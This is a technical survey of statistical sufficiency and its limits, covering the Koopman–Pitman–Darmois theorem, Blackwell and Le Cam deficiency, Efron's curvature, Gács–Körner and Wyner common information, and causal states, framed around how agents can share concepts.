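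Later researchers sought versions of the theorem that need less smoothness. *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) notes that Pitman and Koopman both assumed densities differentiable in the observation and the parameter. Lawrence Brown proved a version under weaker conditions in 1964, and Denny published one for connected sample spaces in 1970. In *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, Hipp (1974) compared these results with a theorem that puts the smoothness condition on the summary. The theorem covers functions that reduce two or more real observations to one number and are *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that in any small region the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. If the distributions all have densities that are positive almost everywhere, such a function can be sufficient only if they form an exponential family.

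For discrete data, such as counts, smoothness has no obvious meaning. *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families* (Denny, 1972) gives a version of the result that refers to neither smoothness nor dimension. Suppose the possible outcomes form a countable set, every distribution in the family gives each outcome a positive probability, and the family is not exponential. Then there is an infinite product set of samples on which no sufficient statistic can take the same value on two samples unless one is a reordering of the other. This is probably the clearest form of the result for a theory of concepts, because it directly describes which distinctions an agent has to keep.

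If there are finitely many possible outcomes, all with positive probability, every family is exponential, because the number of times each outcome occurred is always sufficient. For a die, five counts are enough, since the sixth follows from the number of rolls. But a black-and-white camera with a million pixels has 2^1,000,000 possible images, so a table of their counts, though fixed in length, would be far longer than any record of the images the camera could ever take.

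### Short summaries under the wrong model

The full data are always sufficient, so when people say that a problem "has no sufficient statistic", they usually mean that no short summary is sufficient. The theorem shows that this is normal outside exponential families.

A short summary can fail in a different way if the model under which it is sufficient is wrong. The sum and the sum of squares are easy to compute for any measurements, and the user can compute them without noticing that the measurements did not come from a normal distribution. Lecture notes from Duke University stress that sufficiency has meaning only within a model that nobody contests, and advise anyone who wants to test or compare models to keep more than one model's sufficient statistics. *Sufficient statistic paradox*, a blog post, adds that the mean and variance cannot even show whether a normal model fits. An agent that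 kept only those two numbers therefore cannot discover its mistake from the old data.

Keeping only the average of the measurements can lose considerable accuracy. In Tukey's model with standard deviations of 1 and 10, the wide draws raise the variance of a single measurement from 1 to 1.99, so the average needs about twice as much data to be as accurate as it would be without them. Someone with the full list of measurements could recognise most of the damaging readings and give them little weight.

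The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler remarked in 1973 that sufficiency remained important in theoretical work but had fallen out of favour in descriptive statistics, because it depends so strongly on the assumed form of the distribution. Someone describing a data set often does not have a model yet, and without one they cannot determine which statistics are sufficient.

### Diaconis's puzzle

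*Sufficient statistic paradox* quotes a 1988 lecture in which the statistician Persi Diaconis described a kind of paradox. To be useful, statistics has to reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers that people can interpret, but the theorem seems to imply that this is impossible "unless nature follows highly specialized laws which no one really believes". The same puzzle arises for concepts, because people manage with short summaries of what they see, and it would be surprising if everything they have concepts for followed an exponential family.

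Diaconis suggested two ways around the theorem, which covers only summaries that have a fixed length and lose no information. A summary could grow slowly with the data, or it could stay short and keep nearly all the information. The second option seems more promising for concepts, and statisticians had already found short, nearly sufficient summaries even for the Cauchy distribution.

*KPD is a weak obstruction*, a forum post about the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, instead questions the assumption of independence. Suppose an instrument is noisier on some days than on others, and all the readings from one day share the same noise level. If the readings are normal once the noise level is known, then their sum and sum of squares are sufficient for the centre of that day's readings, whatever the distribution of noise levels. Yet individual readings can take extreme values much more often than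 a normal distribution allows. So heavy-tailed data can have a short exact summary if the readings depend on each other in the right way.

It is less clear how far this gets around the theorem. In the example, the readings are still independent draws from an exponential family once the noise level is known. The post's more general argument starts from inferences that do not depend on the order of the data, but its summary is short mainly because it assumes that only a few totals of powers, such as Σx and Σx², matter. Order also matters for many everyday concepts. As the post's author acknowledges, nobody can tell whether a picture contains a cat after its pixels have been shuffled. In a later version of the theorem meant for concepts, John Wentworth dropped the assumption that observations are identically distributed and weakened the assumption of independence.

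### Changing what counts as the likelihood

Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem*, a paper on power-law distributions, keep independence and change the meaning of "sufficient". Their main example is the Student distribution, another bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. With three degrees of freedom, a setting that fixes how heavy the tails are, its density is proportional to

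[1 + (x−μ)²/3σ²]⁻².

Under the ordinary likelihood, the whole sorted sample is necessary. One can instead estimate μ and σ by maximizing a different function, which statisticians developed for data with outliers. It raises the density of each observation to a chosen power, averages the results over the sample, takes a logarithm and adjusts for the spread of the density. For this Student distribution, the power −½ turns the exponent −2 into 1, which gives a quadratic in x, so the average depends on the data only through Σx and Σx².

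In general, Gayen and Kumar call a summary sufficient with respect to such a function if, for any two samples with the same summary, the function's values differ by an amount that does not depend on the parameter. With the ordinary log-likelihood, this is the classical definition. With their alternative function, they prove a counterpart of the old theorem. Under similar conditions of smoothness and a fixed range, a fixed number of statistics is sufficient only in a *power-law family*, whose densities have the form

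p_θ(x) = Z(θ)[h(x) + w₁(θ)f₁(x) + … + w_k(θ)f_k(x)]^(1/(α−1)),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one and α is a number that also sets the power in the alternative function, α − 1. The exponential has given way to a power, and the Student distributions belong to such families.

The change can also make summaries longer. For counts of successes in a fixed number of trials, the total is sufficient under the ordinary likelihood. Gayen and Kumar show that with α = 2 the total is no longer sufficient, and the summary must record how often each count occurred.

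The result is useful for choosing estimators, but it does not solve Diaconis's puzzle, because a summary can be sufficient in this new sense without keeping all the information. Gayen and Kumar's summary is the same for the sets 2, 3, 7 and 1, 5, 6. Yet under the Student distribution above with σ = 1, the first set favours a centre of 2 over a centre of 6 by about 7 to 1, and the second favours 6 by the same odds, so an agent that had to bet on the centre would still want the full list.

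## 1951 to 1986: summaries that lose a little

Diaconis's more promising way around the theorem was to use a short summary that keeps nearly all the information. Statisticians made "nearly" precise by asking how much worse an agent's decisions become when it has only the summary.

### Blackwell's theorem

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines an *experiment* as any source of data, together with the probabilities of its results under each hypothesis. Three coin tosses are an experiment, and so is a report of which side came up more often. A *decision problem* is a set of actions and the loss from each one under each hypothesis. Experiment A is *more informative* than experiment B if, in every decision problem, an agent with A can achieve any losses that an agent with B can.

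Nobody could check every decision problem one by one. Blackwell's theorem replaces them with a single condition: A is at least as good as B for every decision problem exactly when someone who sees only A's result can simulate B by adding noise. In symbols, there must be a rule Q(y | x) for producing a fake result y from a real result x, such that

P_B(y | θ) = Σ Q(y | x) P_A(x | θ) for every θ.

The rule cannot involve θ, since the person using it does not know θ.

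If B can be simulated from A, an agent with A can do at least as well as an agent with B, because it can produce a fake result of B and then do whatever it would have done with a real one. The converse takes some geometry. An experiment with finitely many results is a table of probabilities, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The experiments that can be simulated from A form a convex set, because choosing at random between two simulation rules gives another rule. If B lies outside this set, a flat surface separates B from the set, so there are numbers c(y,θ) for which the total Σ c(y,θ) P(y | θ) is higher for B than for anything simulated from A. If all hypotheses are equally likely and an agent earns c(y,θ) for naming y when θ is true, an agent who sees B and names its result will earn more on average than any agent who sees A.

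In 1951 Blackwell had proved the converse only for two hypotheses. Sherman and Stein proved it for any experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

### One summary, several goals

Anyone who has the full data can compute a summary of it. By Blackwell's theorem, the summary is as good as the data for every decision about θ exactly when one can also simulate the data from the summary. This condition is equivalent to sufficiency. For example, someone who knows only that three tosses gave two heads can pick one of the three possible orders at random, and the simulated sequence will have the right probabilities whichever coin was tossed. Agents with very different goals can therefore all use the number of heads in place of the full sequence.

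A summary made for one goal may not be enough for another. Suppose each of the two coins is equally likely to be drawn from the bag. One agent guesses which coin was drawn and wants to be right as often as possible. A second, more cautious agent can either bet that it was the 80% coin, winning 1 point if it was and losing 10 if it wasn't, or decline to bet.

| Summary of three tosses | First agent's correct guesses | Second agent's average winnings |
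|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 89.6% | 0.216 |
| Which side came up more often | 89.6% | 0 |
| Whether all three were heads | 75.2% | 0.216 |

The second row gives the first agent everything it can use, but it is useless to the second, cautious agent, whose bet needs odds of more than 10 to 1. A majority of heads makes the 80% coin only 8.6 times as likely as the other. Three heads give odds of 64 to 1, so the third row gives the cautious agent everything it can use, though it serves the first agent badly.

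Blackwell gives a simple test for comparing two experiments when there are two hypotheses and each experiment has two possible results. The test starts from even odds and uses the probability of the first hypothesis after each result. One experiment is more informative than the other exactly when the range between its two probabilities contains the other's range. The probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90 in the second row, and 0.33 and 0.98 in the third. Neither range contains the other, so which summary is better depends on the goal.

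The same ranking applies to agents who only want accurate beliefs. Pruss (2025) explains in a blog post that when Blackwell's condition holds for a question, one experiment beats another under every reasonable score for accuracy on that question.

"Every decision problem" here covers only problems whose payoffs depend on θ. An agent rewarded for saying how the first toss landed would need to know that toss, which often can't be determined from the number of heads. Two agents with different goals can share a sufficient summary, but their goals have to concern the same target.

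### Le Cam's deficiency

Tiny changes in probabilities can change Blackwell's ranking. In one of Blackwell's examples, a coin lands heads with probability 0, ½ or 1 under three different hypotheses. By reporting the real toss half the time and a fair toss otherwise, one can simulate a coin with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¾. But one cannot simulate a coin with probabilities ¼, 0.51 and ¾, because the middle probability in any simulation is halfway between the other two. The closest simulation is off by 0.005 under each hypothesis, which would hardly matter.

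The statistician Lucien Le Cam turned this error into a measure, in work from the 1950s that he published in 1964. The *deficiency* of A relative to B is

δ(A, B) = min over rules Q of the max over θ of ‖P_sim(· | θ) − P_B(· | θ)‖,

where P_sim is the distribution of the simulated results, and the double bars stand for the largest difference in the probability of any event. (Some authors use twice this number.) If losses lie between 0 and 1, an agent with A can match any strategy for B with at most δ of extra average loss under every hypothesis. No smaller number guarantees this for every decision problem.

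Take the summary that records only which side won. When there are two hypotheses, the deficiency equals the largest increase in wrong guesses that the summary can cause, over all possible priors. With even odds at the start, the increase is zero. The worst prior gives the 80% coin a probability of 0.104. An agent who knows only which side won can then do no better than a 10.4% error rate. An agent who knows the number of heads should guess the 80% coin only after three heads, and its error rate is

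0.104 × 0.488 + 0.896 × 0.008 = 0.058.

The difference, 0.046, is the deficiency. For the summary that records whether all three tosses were heads, the deficiency is 0.226. *On Experiments* (2025) shows how to compute deficiencies by linear programming, a standard method that also works when there are too many hypotheses to calculate them by hand.

The guaranteed limit on an agent's loss grows with the range of its payoffs. The cautious agent's payoffs span 11 points, so its limit is 0.51, and its actual loss is 0.216. A small deficiency therefore doesn't protect an agent for whom a rare mistake is a disaster.

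Deficiency also applies to the agent who thought the chance of heads might depend on the previous flip, but by no more than 0.001. If this agent keeps only the number of heads in four flips, it needs 5 classes instead of 14, and the deficiency is at most 0.006. Replacing the true process with independent flips changes the probability for each of the last three flips by at most 0.001, so no event's probability changes by more than 0.003. The simulation can add at most the same error again.

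### A large sample as a single reading

Suppose someone measures θ once, with an instrument whose error is normal and has a known spread. As a function of θ, the log-likelihood is a parabola with its peak at the reading. A large sample from a smooth model gives nearly the same picture. If θ̂ is the *maximum likelihood estimate*, meaning the position of the peak, then, as the lecture notes *Quadratic approximation and normal asymptotics* derive,

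ℓ(θ) ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − ½ J (θ − θ̂)²,

where J measures how sharp the peak is. A single normal reading of θ̂ with variance 1/J would give the same parabola.

The approximation improves as the sample grows. With n observations, the plausible values of θ lie within about 1/√n of the peak. Over that distance the squared term stays about the same size, because n × (1/√n)² = 1, while the cubed term that the formula leaves out shrinks like n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n. Statisticians call this *local asymptotic normality*. Within this range, the deficiency between the full sample and the single normal reading goes to zero in both directions, so the estimate alone is nearly sufficient. J doesn't have to be stored, because θ̂ determines it approximately in a large sample. A model with k parameters therefore needs only k numbers, however many observations there are.

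*Maximum Likelihood Estimation* gives the classical conditions: the range of possible data is the same for every θ, the density has three derivatives in θ, and the average sharpness per observation is finite. The families that meet these conditions, such as the Cauchy family, form a much wider class than the exponential families that exact summaries of fixed length require.

Many different formulas give an *efficient* estimate, one whose error in large samples is as small as possible. Any two such estimates differ by much less than the error of either. This helps with sharing, because two agents with the same model family can use different methods and still get nearly the same number, even though neither number is exactly sufficient.

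### What the Cauchy estimate loses

Efron (1975) quantified the loss in *Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem*. He pictured a one-parameter exponential family as a straight line through the space of all probability distributions and measured how much other families curve.

An example that goes back to Fisher shows why curvature matters. A point lies on a circle of known radius ρ, and an instrument reads its position with a normal error of standard deviation 1 in each direction. The best estimate of the point's angle is the angle of the reading. This estimate ignores the reading's distance from the centre of the circle, which has the same distribution wherever the point is. But the distance shows how much to trust the estimate, because a reading near the centre could easily have come from a point at almost any angle. The curvature is 1/ρ, so the problem fades as the circle gets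 larger.

For a general family, let ℓ′ and ℓ″ be the first and second derivatives of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to θ. The average of −ℓ″ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how well an observation separates neighbouring values of θ. In an exponential family in its simplest form, ℓ″ is the same for all data. Elsewhere it varies, and Efron, in *Exponential Families in Theory and Practice*, defines the squared curvature as

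γ² = (variance of ℓ″ that ℓ′ does not account for) / (average of −ℓ″)².

For a Cauchy distribution with centre θ and scale 1, write u = x − θ. Then

ℓ′ = 2u / (1 + u²) and ℓ″ = −2(1 − u²) / (1 + u²)².

The average of −ℓ″ is 1/2 and the variance of ℓ″ is 5/8. By symmetry ℓ′ and ℓ″ are uncorrelated, so ℓ′ accounts for none of that variance, and γ² = (5/8) / (1/2)² = 2.5.

*Distributed Estimation, Information Loss and Exponential Families* (2014) gives Efron's result that, as n grows, the Fisher information lost by keeping only the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the squared statistical curvature, γ², times the information in one observation. For the Cauchy distribution, the loss is two and a half observations' worth. With 1,000 Cauchy measurements, the estimate alone therefore holds about as much information as 997.5 of them, while an exact summary has to list all 1,000.

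Some short summaries do worse. Vos (2022), in *Generalized Estimators, Slope, Efficiency, and Fisher Information Bounds*, tabulates the information lost by keeping only the median. The median of 15 Cauchy observations carries as much information as 10.8 observations, and the median of 31 carries as much as 23.4. In large samples the median loses about 19% of the information, which for 1,000 measurements is equivalent to losing about 190 of them.

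The maximum likelihood estimate also has problems in small samples. Efron treats curvature as large when γ²/n is at least 1/8, which for the Cauchy means 20 observations or fewer. With 20, the sharpness of the peak typically differs from its expected value by about 35%, and the estimate alone doesn't show whether the peak is sharper or flatter than expected. Vos simulated 100,000 samples of 15. Intervals around the estimate that should have missed the true centre 5% of the time missed it 7.5% of the time, and they missed more often when the peak was flat. Storing the sharpness as a second number would help. Fisher's remedy was to interpret the estimate together with an *ancillary* statistic, one whose distribution does not depend on θ. For the Cauchy, this is the set of gaps between the sorted observations. The gaps recover all the information the estimate loses, but storing them with the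 estimate is equivalent to storing the complete sorted list.

Fisher information is also an incomplete measure of loss, because it reflects only how well the data distinguish neighbouring values of θ. *A note on insufficiency and the preservation of Fisher information* (Pollard, 2011) discusses a model in which a summary keeps all the Fisher information but isn't sufficient.

### Few parameters, many observations

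Short summaries thus survive outside exponential families, but under conditions that a mind learning about the world will often not meet.

The approximation needs enough data for the likelihood to have one clear peak. Two Cauchy measurements at 0 and 10 make centres of 0.1 and 9.9 equally likely, and either is nearly seven times as likely as a centre of 5. A single estimate can't convey both peaks. In some models, even more data may not produce a parabola. Suppose the data come from a mixture of two normal distributions with unknown centres and unknown proportions. If the two centres are equal, the proportions make no difference, and the likelihood has a flat ridge instead of the peak the theory predicts. Ghosh (2026) lists mixtures and latent-variable models among those whose finite-sample behaviour can depart systematically from the classical predictions.

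The model family also has to be nearly right, and closer to right as the sample grows. An agent can't detect from four flips that the chance of heads shifts by 0.002 depending on the previous flip. It could detect this from several million flips, but not if it had kept only the number of heads. So the many observations that the parabola needs also make a slightly wrong family harmful. If the family is badly wrong, as when an agent treats Cauchy data as normal and keeps only the mean, more data doesn't help.

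For a rich model of the world, the hardest condition to meet is a fixed number of parameters. Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, asked how much an agent loses if it has m observations instead of n. Le Cam bounded one measure of the loss by √(2D(n − m)/n), where D reflects the dimension of the set of hypotheses. If D is fixed, one missing observation matters less as n grows. If D grows as fast as n, the bound does not shrink. Le Cam gave infinite-dimensional examples in which the deficiency from one missing observation stays away from zero.

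For example, suppose a world has an enormous number of places, each black or white, and every observation reveals the colour of one place chosen at random. An agent earns a point for correctly naming the colours of n different places. With n observations it almost always succeeds. With n − 1 it has to guess one colour, so it succeeds half the time, whether n is ten or ten million. Because each observation is about something new, a summary can't average them and can leave out almost nothing.

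Parts of such a world can still have short summaries. Suppose someone weighs thousands of objects twice each on the same scale, whose error has an unknown variance. Each object's weight is a separate parameter, and as the number of objects grows, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance converges to half the true value. Doubling the estimate corrects this. An agent who cares about the scale therefore needs only one number, though an agent who cares about the objects needs one for each.

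Whether a summary's loss matters for a concept depends on how many observations bear on that concept, which may be few even in a huge data set. *The Curved Exponential Family of Cylindrical Distributions* (2026), which studies a model for data that include directions, finds that the information lost to curvature is negligible in large samples but matters for small components of a mixture. A learner with a million photographs of animals may have only a dozen of some rare species, and for that species it would do better to keep the photographs than a summary of them.

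## 1973 to 1975: measuring what two variables have in common

Two agents who watch the same coin flips have the same data, but people and machines mostly don't. Suppose Alice sees a dog run past the window while Bob, in the garden, hears it bark. For both to learn the concept "dog", it has to come from something that the sight and the sound share. Mutual information measures how many bits two signals share, but it does not pick out a variable that contains those bits. Péter Gács and János Körner proposed a way to choose such a variable in 1973, and Aaron Wyner proposed another in 1975.

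### What each observer can work out alone

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, explain Gács and Körner's idea with two camera systems that watch the same road junction and use different labels. Suppose the labels occur together with these probabilities:

| System A \ System B | sedan | SUV | heavy vehicle | pedestrian | cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
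| car | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Each system's label shows whether the object is a light vehicle, a heavy vehicle or a person, and the two labels always agree on this. Neither label is enough on its own to classify the object more finely. For example, System A's label does not distinguish a sedan from an SUV.

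The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that both observers can compute separately:

K(X;Y) = max H(W), where W = f(X) = g(Y).

We find W by linking a row label and a column label whenever their cell is above zero. Linked labels must get the same value of W, because they can occur together and the observers must then agree. The finest W gives each connected block of labels its own value. Here the blocks have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so K is 1.5 bits. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) proves that this W is unique apart from the names of its values.

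Unfortunately, even a very rare error can merge two blocks. If System A labels one SUV in a million as a truck, that cell is no longer zero, the light and heavy vehicles merge into one block, and K drops to 0.81 bits. An equally rare confusion between vehicles and people would bring K to zero. The mutual information would hardly change. Banerjee and Griffith (2015), in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, note that K depends only on which cells are zero.

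Banerjee and Griffith also connect K to *common knowledge*, a term from game theory for what everybody knows, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on. Suppose Alice sees a fair coin toss directly, while Bob sees it through a camera that goes blank half the time. If the coin lands heads and the camera works, both know that it landed heads. But Alice can't tell whether the camera worked, so she doesn't know that Bob knows. In the table for this example, the blank screen can occur with either heads or tails, so it joins them into one block. K is therefore zero, even though Bob's screen carries half a bit of information about the toss.

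Gács and Körner showed that the observers cannot agree on more than K bits per pair, even if they collect long sequences of independent pairs and their answers may differ with a small probability that goes to zero. If K is zero, they may be unable to agree reliably on even one fair bit. *Non interactive simulation of correlated distributions is decidable* (2017) gives the best strategy for two correlated normal signals: each observer reports whether its first reading is positive or negative. With a correlation of 0.98, those reports differ 6.4% of the time, and taking more readings cannot lower that rate.

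### What explains the correlation

Now suppose two microphones record the same speaker, each with its own background noise. No one can compute the voice exactly from one recording alone. But for anyone who knows the voice, one recording gives no further information about the other.

Wyner used this second property. His common information is

C(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;W),

where the minimum is over every variable W that makes X and Y conditionally independent. W doesn't have to be a function of the signals, so it is generally a latent variable and not a statistic. The minimum is needed because a complete copy of X would also make the signals independent, while including a great deal that has nothing to do with Y.

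Wyner began with signals that each consist of a private part and an identical shared part. The obvious measure of what such signals have in common is the entropy of the shared part. On the opening page of his paper, he considered using Gács and Körner's quantity to extend this measure to other signals and concluded that it does not work. Tan (2021) reproduces that page in *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation*.

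Both quantities also have a practical meaning in a network that Robert Gray and Wyner studied. A sender has long records of X and Y, and must get X to one receiver and Y to another. One link reaches both receivers, and each also has a private link. C is the smallest load on the shared link that keeps total traffic as low as possible. K is the largest load the shared link can carry without sending either receiver more than it needs. Viswanatha, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources*, credit this description of K to Rudolf Ahlswede and Körner.

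Mutual information always lies between the two:

K(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C(X;Y).

For the left side, if both observers can compute W, the information they share is W itself plus whatever dependence remains once W is known. So I(X;Y) = H(W) + I(X;Y | W), which is at least H(W). For the right side, if the signals are independent given W, X gives no further information about Y once W is known. So I(X;Y) is at most I(X;W), which is at most I(X,Y;W).

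All three quantities are equal exactly when the two observers' signals are independent given the variable that both can compute. In the traffic table without errors, once the block is known, one label gives no further information about the other, and all three quantities are 1.5 bits. Karakasis and Saad point out that both inequalities are strict in every other case.

### Two bits that almost always agree

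Let X and Y be fair bits that agree with probability 1 − p. If p is above zero, all four combinations are possible, so there is only one block and K = 0. The other two quantities are

I(X;Y) = 1 − h(p) and C(X;Y) = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a),

where h(p) is the entropy of one toss of a coin with bias p, and a = ½(1 − √(1−2p)).

The number a comes from Wyner's choice of W, a hidden fair bit. Each observer sees a copy of W that is wrong with probability a, independently of the other copy. The copies disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2a(1−a) = p. The pair's entropy is 1 + h(p) bits. Once W is known, h(a) bits of uncertainty remain about each copy, and subtracting these 2h(a) bits from the pair's entropy gives C.

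| Probability of disagreement, p | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.610 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the two variables disagree once in a hundred times (p = 0.01), K falls from 1 bit to 0, while C falls by only 0.010 bits. In Gray and Wyner's network, a sender who follows Wyner then puts 0.990 bits per pair on the shared link and 0.046 on each private link, for a total of 1.08. A sender who gives neither receiver anything superfluous can't use the shared link and has to send 2 bits per pair.

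C is less helpful if the aim is for two agents to find the same variable. Each observer's own bit matches W 99.5% of the time, but even both bits together do not determine W with certainty. Alice could also treat her own bit X as the explanation, since the two signals are independent given X too, and Bob could do the same with Y. X and Y each take exactly 1 bit, only 0.010 bits more than W, so an agent would need a very strict preference for short explanations to choose W over its own bit. The later theory of natural latents requires a variable to explain the correlation and also to be readable from each signal, at least approximately.

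### Normal signals and more observers

For two normal signals with correlation ρ, Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, give

I(X;Y) = ½ log₂ [1/(1−ρ²)] and C(X;Y) = ½ log₂ [(1+|ρ|)/(1−|ρ|)].

K is zero unless the correlation is perfect. With ρ = 0.98, the mutual information is 2.33 bits and C is 3.31 bits. C exceeds the mutual information by log₂(1+|ρ|), which is at most one bit.

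Sula and Gastpar also worked out how much shorter W can be if it leaves a little dependence between the signals. With ρ = 0.5, W takes 0.79 bits if it explains all the dependence, but only 0.62 bits if it leaves 0.01 bits unexplained. This small allowance shortens W considerably, much as it did for sufficient statistics.

Adding observers pushes K down and C up. Karakasis and Saad describe an example in which each pair among three people shares a coin toss that the third person can't see. For any two of them, K and C are both 1 bit. For all three together, K is zero, because no toss is visible to everyone, but C is 3 bits, because explaining all the correlations requires all three tosses. K is therefore closer than C to a measure of what a whole community shares.

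However, C can rise without the observers sharing a more complicated concept. For normal signals that all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, C is 0.79 bits for two observers and 3.33 bits for a hundred. The hidden variable W can be the same in both cases, but a hundred noisy readings give much more information about it than two do.

### Two signals, two sufficient statistics

We can also look for what two variables share by reducing each one to its minimal sufficient statistic for the other. To reduce X, we group together all values of X that give the same probabilities for Y. We then group the values of Y in the same way, by the probabilities they give for X.

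In the original traffic table, System A's statistic merges "truck" and "bus", since both always go with "heavy vehicle". System B's statistic merges "sedan" with "SUV" and "pedestrian" with "cyclist". Both systems end up with light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person. But neither of the two noisy bits can be reduced, so Alice and Bob each keep their own bit as their statistic, and the two statistics differ 1% of the time when p = 0.01.

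The two statistics are the same variable, apart from labels, exactly when K, I and C are equal. If the statistics are the same, both observers can compute the variable and it makes their signals independent, which is the condition for K, I and C to be equal. Conversely, if the Gács–Körner variable makes the signals independent, it is sufficient for both observers. It is also minimal, because different blocks allow different values of the other signal.

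The rare labelling error therefore makes these statistics larger, while it makes K smaller. If System A calls one SUV in a million a truck, then "truck" and "bus" no longer give identical probabilities for System B's label, so they must stay separate, as must "sedan" and "SUV". The two statistics grow from 1.5 bits each to 1.74 and 1.99 bits, while the largest variable that both systems can compute shrinks to 0.81 bits.

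James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017), in *Trimming the Independent Fat*, proved that replacing both signals with their statistics at once loses no mutual information. This isn't obvious, because each statistic is sufficient for the other complete signal, and the replacement discards part of that signal. If S is the statistic computed from X and T is the one computed from Y, then I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) because S is sufficient. T is sufficient too, so X and Y are independent given T. Since S is a function of X, S and Y are also independent given T. T therefore keeps all the information Y has about S, so I(S;Y) = I(S;T).

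James and colleagues extended the result to three signals. They conjectured that it holds for any number of signals and that the replacement also preserves K and C. For two signals, the conjecture about K is easy to check. Y's block is a function of Y, and X determines it, so the block can be worked out from the probabilities of Y given X. The statistic S therefore preserves the block, and by the same argument so does T.

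Two agents can thus each discard their private details without weakening the connection between their summaries. If Alice's signal also included an unrelated coin toss, her statistic would drop it. But her summary would still be her noisy bit, and removing more information from it would not turn it into Bob's.

### Networks that learn a shared variable

For images, nobody can write down the joint probability table, so researchers have used neural networks to look for the shared part. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) uses a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs the images from them. The network gives each pair of images a common code, which it should be able to compute from either image, and gives each image a private code. Training penalises the network when the two images produce different common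 codes.

In one experiment, both images in a pair showed an object of the same size and shape from the same angle, while the colours of the object, floor and wall varied independently. The network had no labels for any of these properties. Its common code carried at least 2.73 of the 3 bits needed to specify the size, 1.98 of 2 bits for the shape and 3.83 of 3.91 bits for the angle. It held no measurable information about the colours, almost all of which was in the private codes. For pairs of randomly rotated handwritten digits, the common code mostly captured which digit was shown, and the private codes captured rotation and line thickness.

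These separations are clean, but the researchers had built the image pairs so that an exact common part existed. Their definition relaxes Gács and Körner's by letting the common code be random, provided that both images give the same probabilities for it. This makes no difference for the noisy bits, because the probabilities must match for any two values that can occur together. They must therefore be the same throughout a block, so the code carries no information. The method is usable on noisy data because training only penalises disagreement instead of forbidding it. The two encoders also learn together and are rewarded for matching, an advantage that separately trained agents would not have.

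De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, built a neural version of Gray and Wyner's network, with one shared channel and two private ones. Each receiver had to perform a task, such as recognising objects, instead of recovering the full input. On artificial data, the shared channel carried more than the estimated mutual information when the network was trained to minimise total traffic, and less when it was trained to minimise the combined traffic received by the two receivers. This ordering matches the theory, although the measured rates were well above the theoretical ones. Across three computer-vision experiments, the system used about 82% less total traffic on average than separate systems for each task, at comparable accuracy.

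The researchers also tested the system on coloured digits, with one receiver identifying the digit and the other the colour. The system put most of the information on the shared channel when every digit had its own colour, and left that channel nearly empty when colours were random. It compressed less well when each digit could have several colours and the digits' sets of colours overlapped. Digit and colour then had 1.4 bits of mutual information, but little of it could be separated out and sent to both receivers.

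## 1989 to 2026: summaries for prediction

Suppose one of the two signals is everything an agent has observed so far, and the other is everything it will observe later. The minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future is then the smallest memory that lets the agent predict as well as if it remembered everything.

A summary of the past for predicting the future depends only on the probabilities that an agent gives to observations, so two agents can agree on it without sharing a model family, which they needed when the target was a parameter. Alice has a biased die in mind and Bob has a neural network, but if they would offer the same odds on every possible sequence, they must group pasts in the same way. The same goes for the agent who bets on heads by the rule (s+1)/(n+2) and the agent who treats every bias as equally likely.

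### Causal states

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young gave this idea its best-known form in 1989. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂).

A sequence of fair coin tosses has one causal state, because the past doesn't help predict the next toss, while a sequence that alternates strictly between 0 and 1 has two. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), the method developed from attempts to identify chaos in turbulent fluids. In *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi counts at least six independent inventions of the idea, the oldest by the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s. The physicist Peter Grassberger disputes that Crutchfield and Young were first.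 Shalizi also warns that "causal" is a loose word here, because the definition concerns what an observer can predict by watching, not what would happen if somebody intervened.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the causal states are the unique minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future. They are sufficient because every past in a state gives the same predictions as the state itself. If another classification puts pasts from two causal states in one class, the best prediction from that class is an average of two different distributions. This average has more entropy than the distributions have on average, so the class predicts worse than the full past. Any other sufficient classification can therefore only subdivide the causal states, which makes the causal state a function of the smaller classes. A sufficient classification of the same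 size must be the same one with different labels. These results ignore sets of pasts with probability zero. The proof assumes discrete observations at discrete times, probabilities that do not change over time, and an agent who knows those probabilities exactly.

An agent that keeps only the causal state can update it without consulting the past again. If two pasts give the same probability to every future, this includes the futures that begin with heads, so their predictions still match after a toss lands heads. Summaries for narrower targets often lack this property. For example, suppose an agent that predicts only the next toss has merged one head in two tosses with fifty heads in a hundred. If that toss lands heads, the probability of another head should be 0.60 in the first case and 0.505 in the second, but the agent can no longer tell which case it is in. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe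 causal states as optimal for the hardest job, predicting futures of every length.

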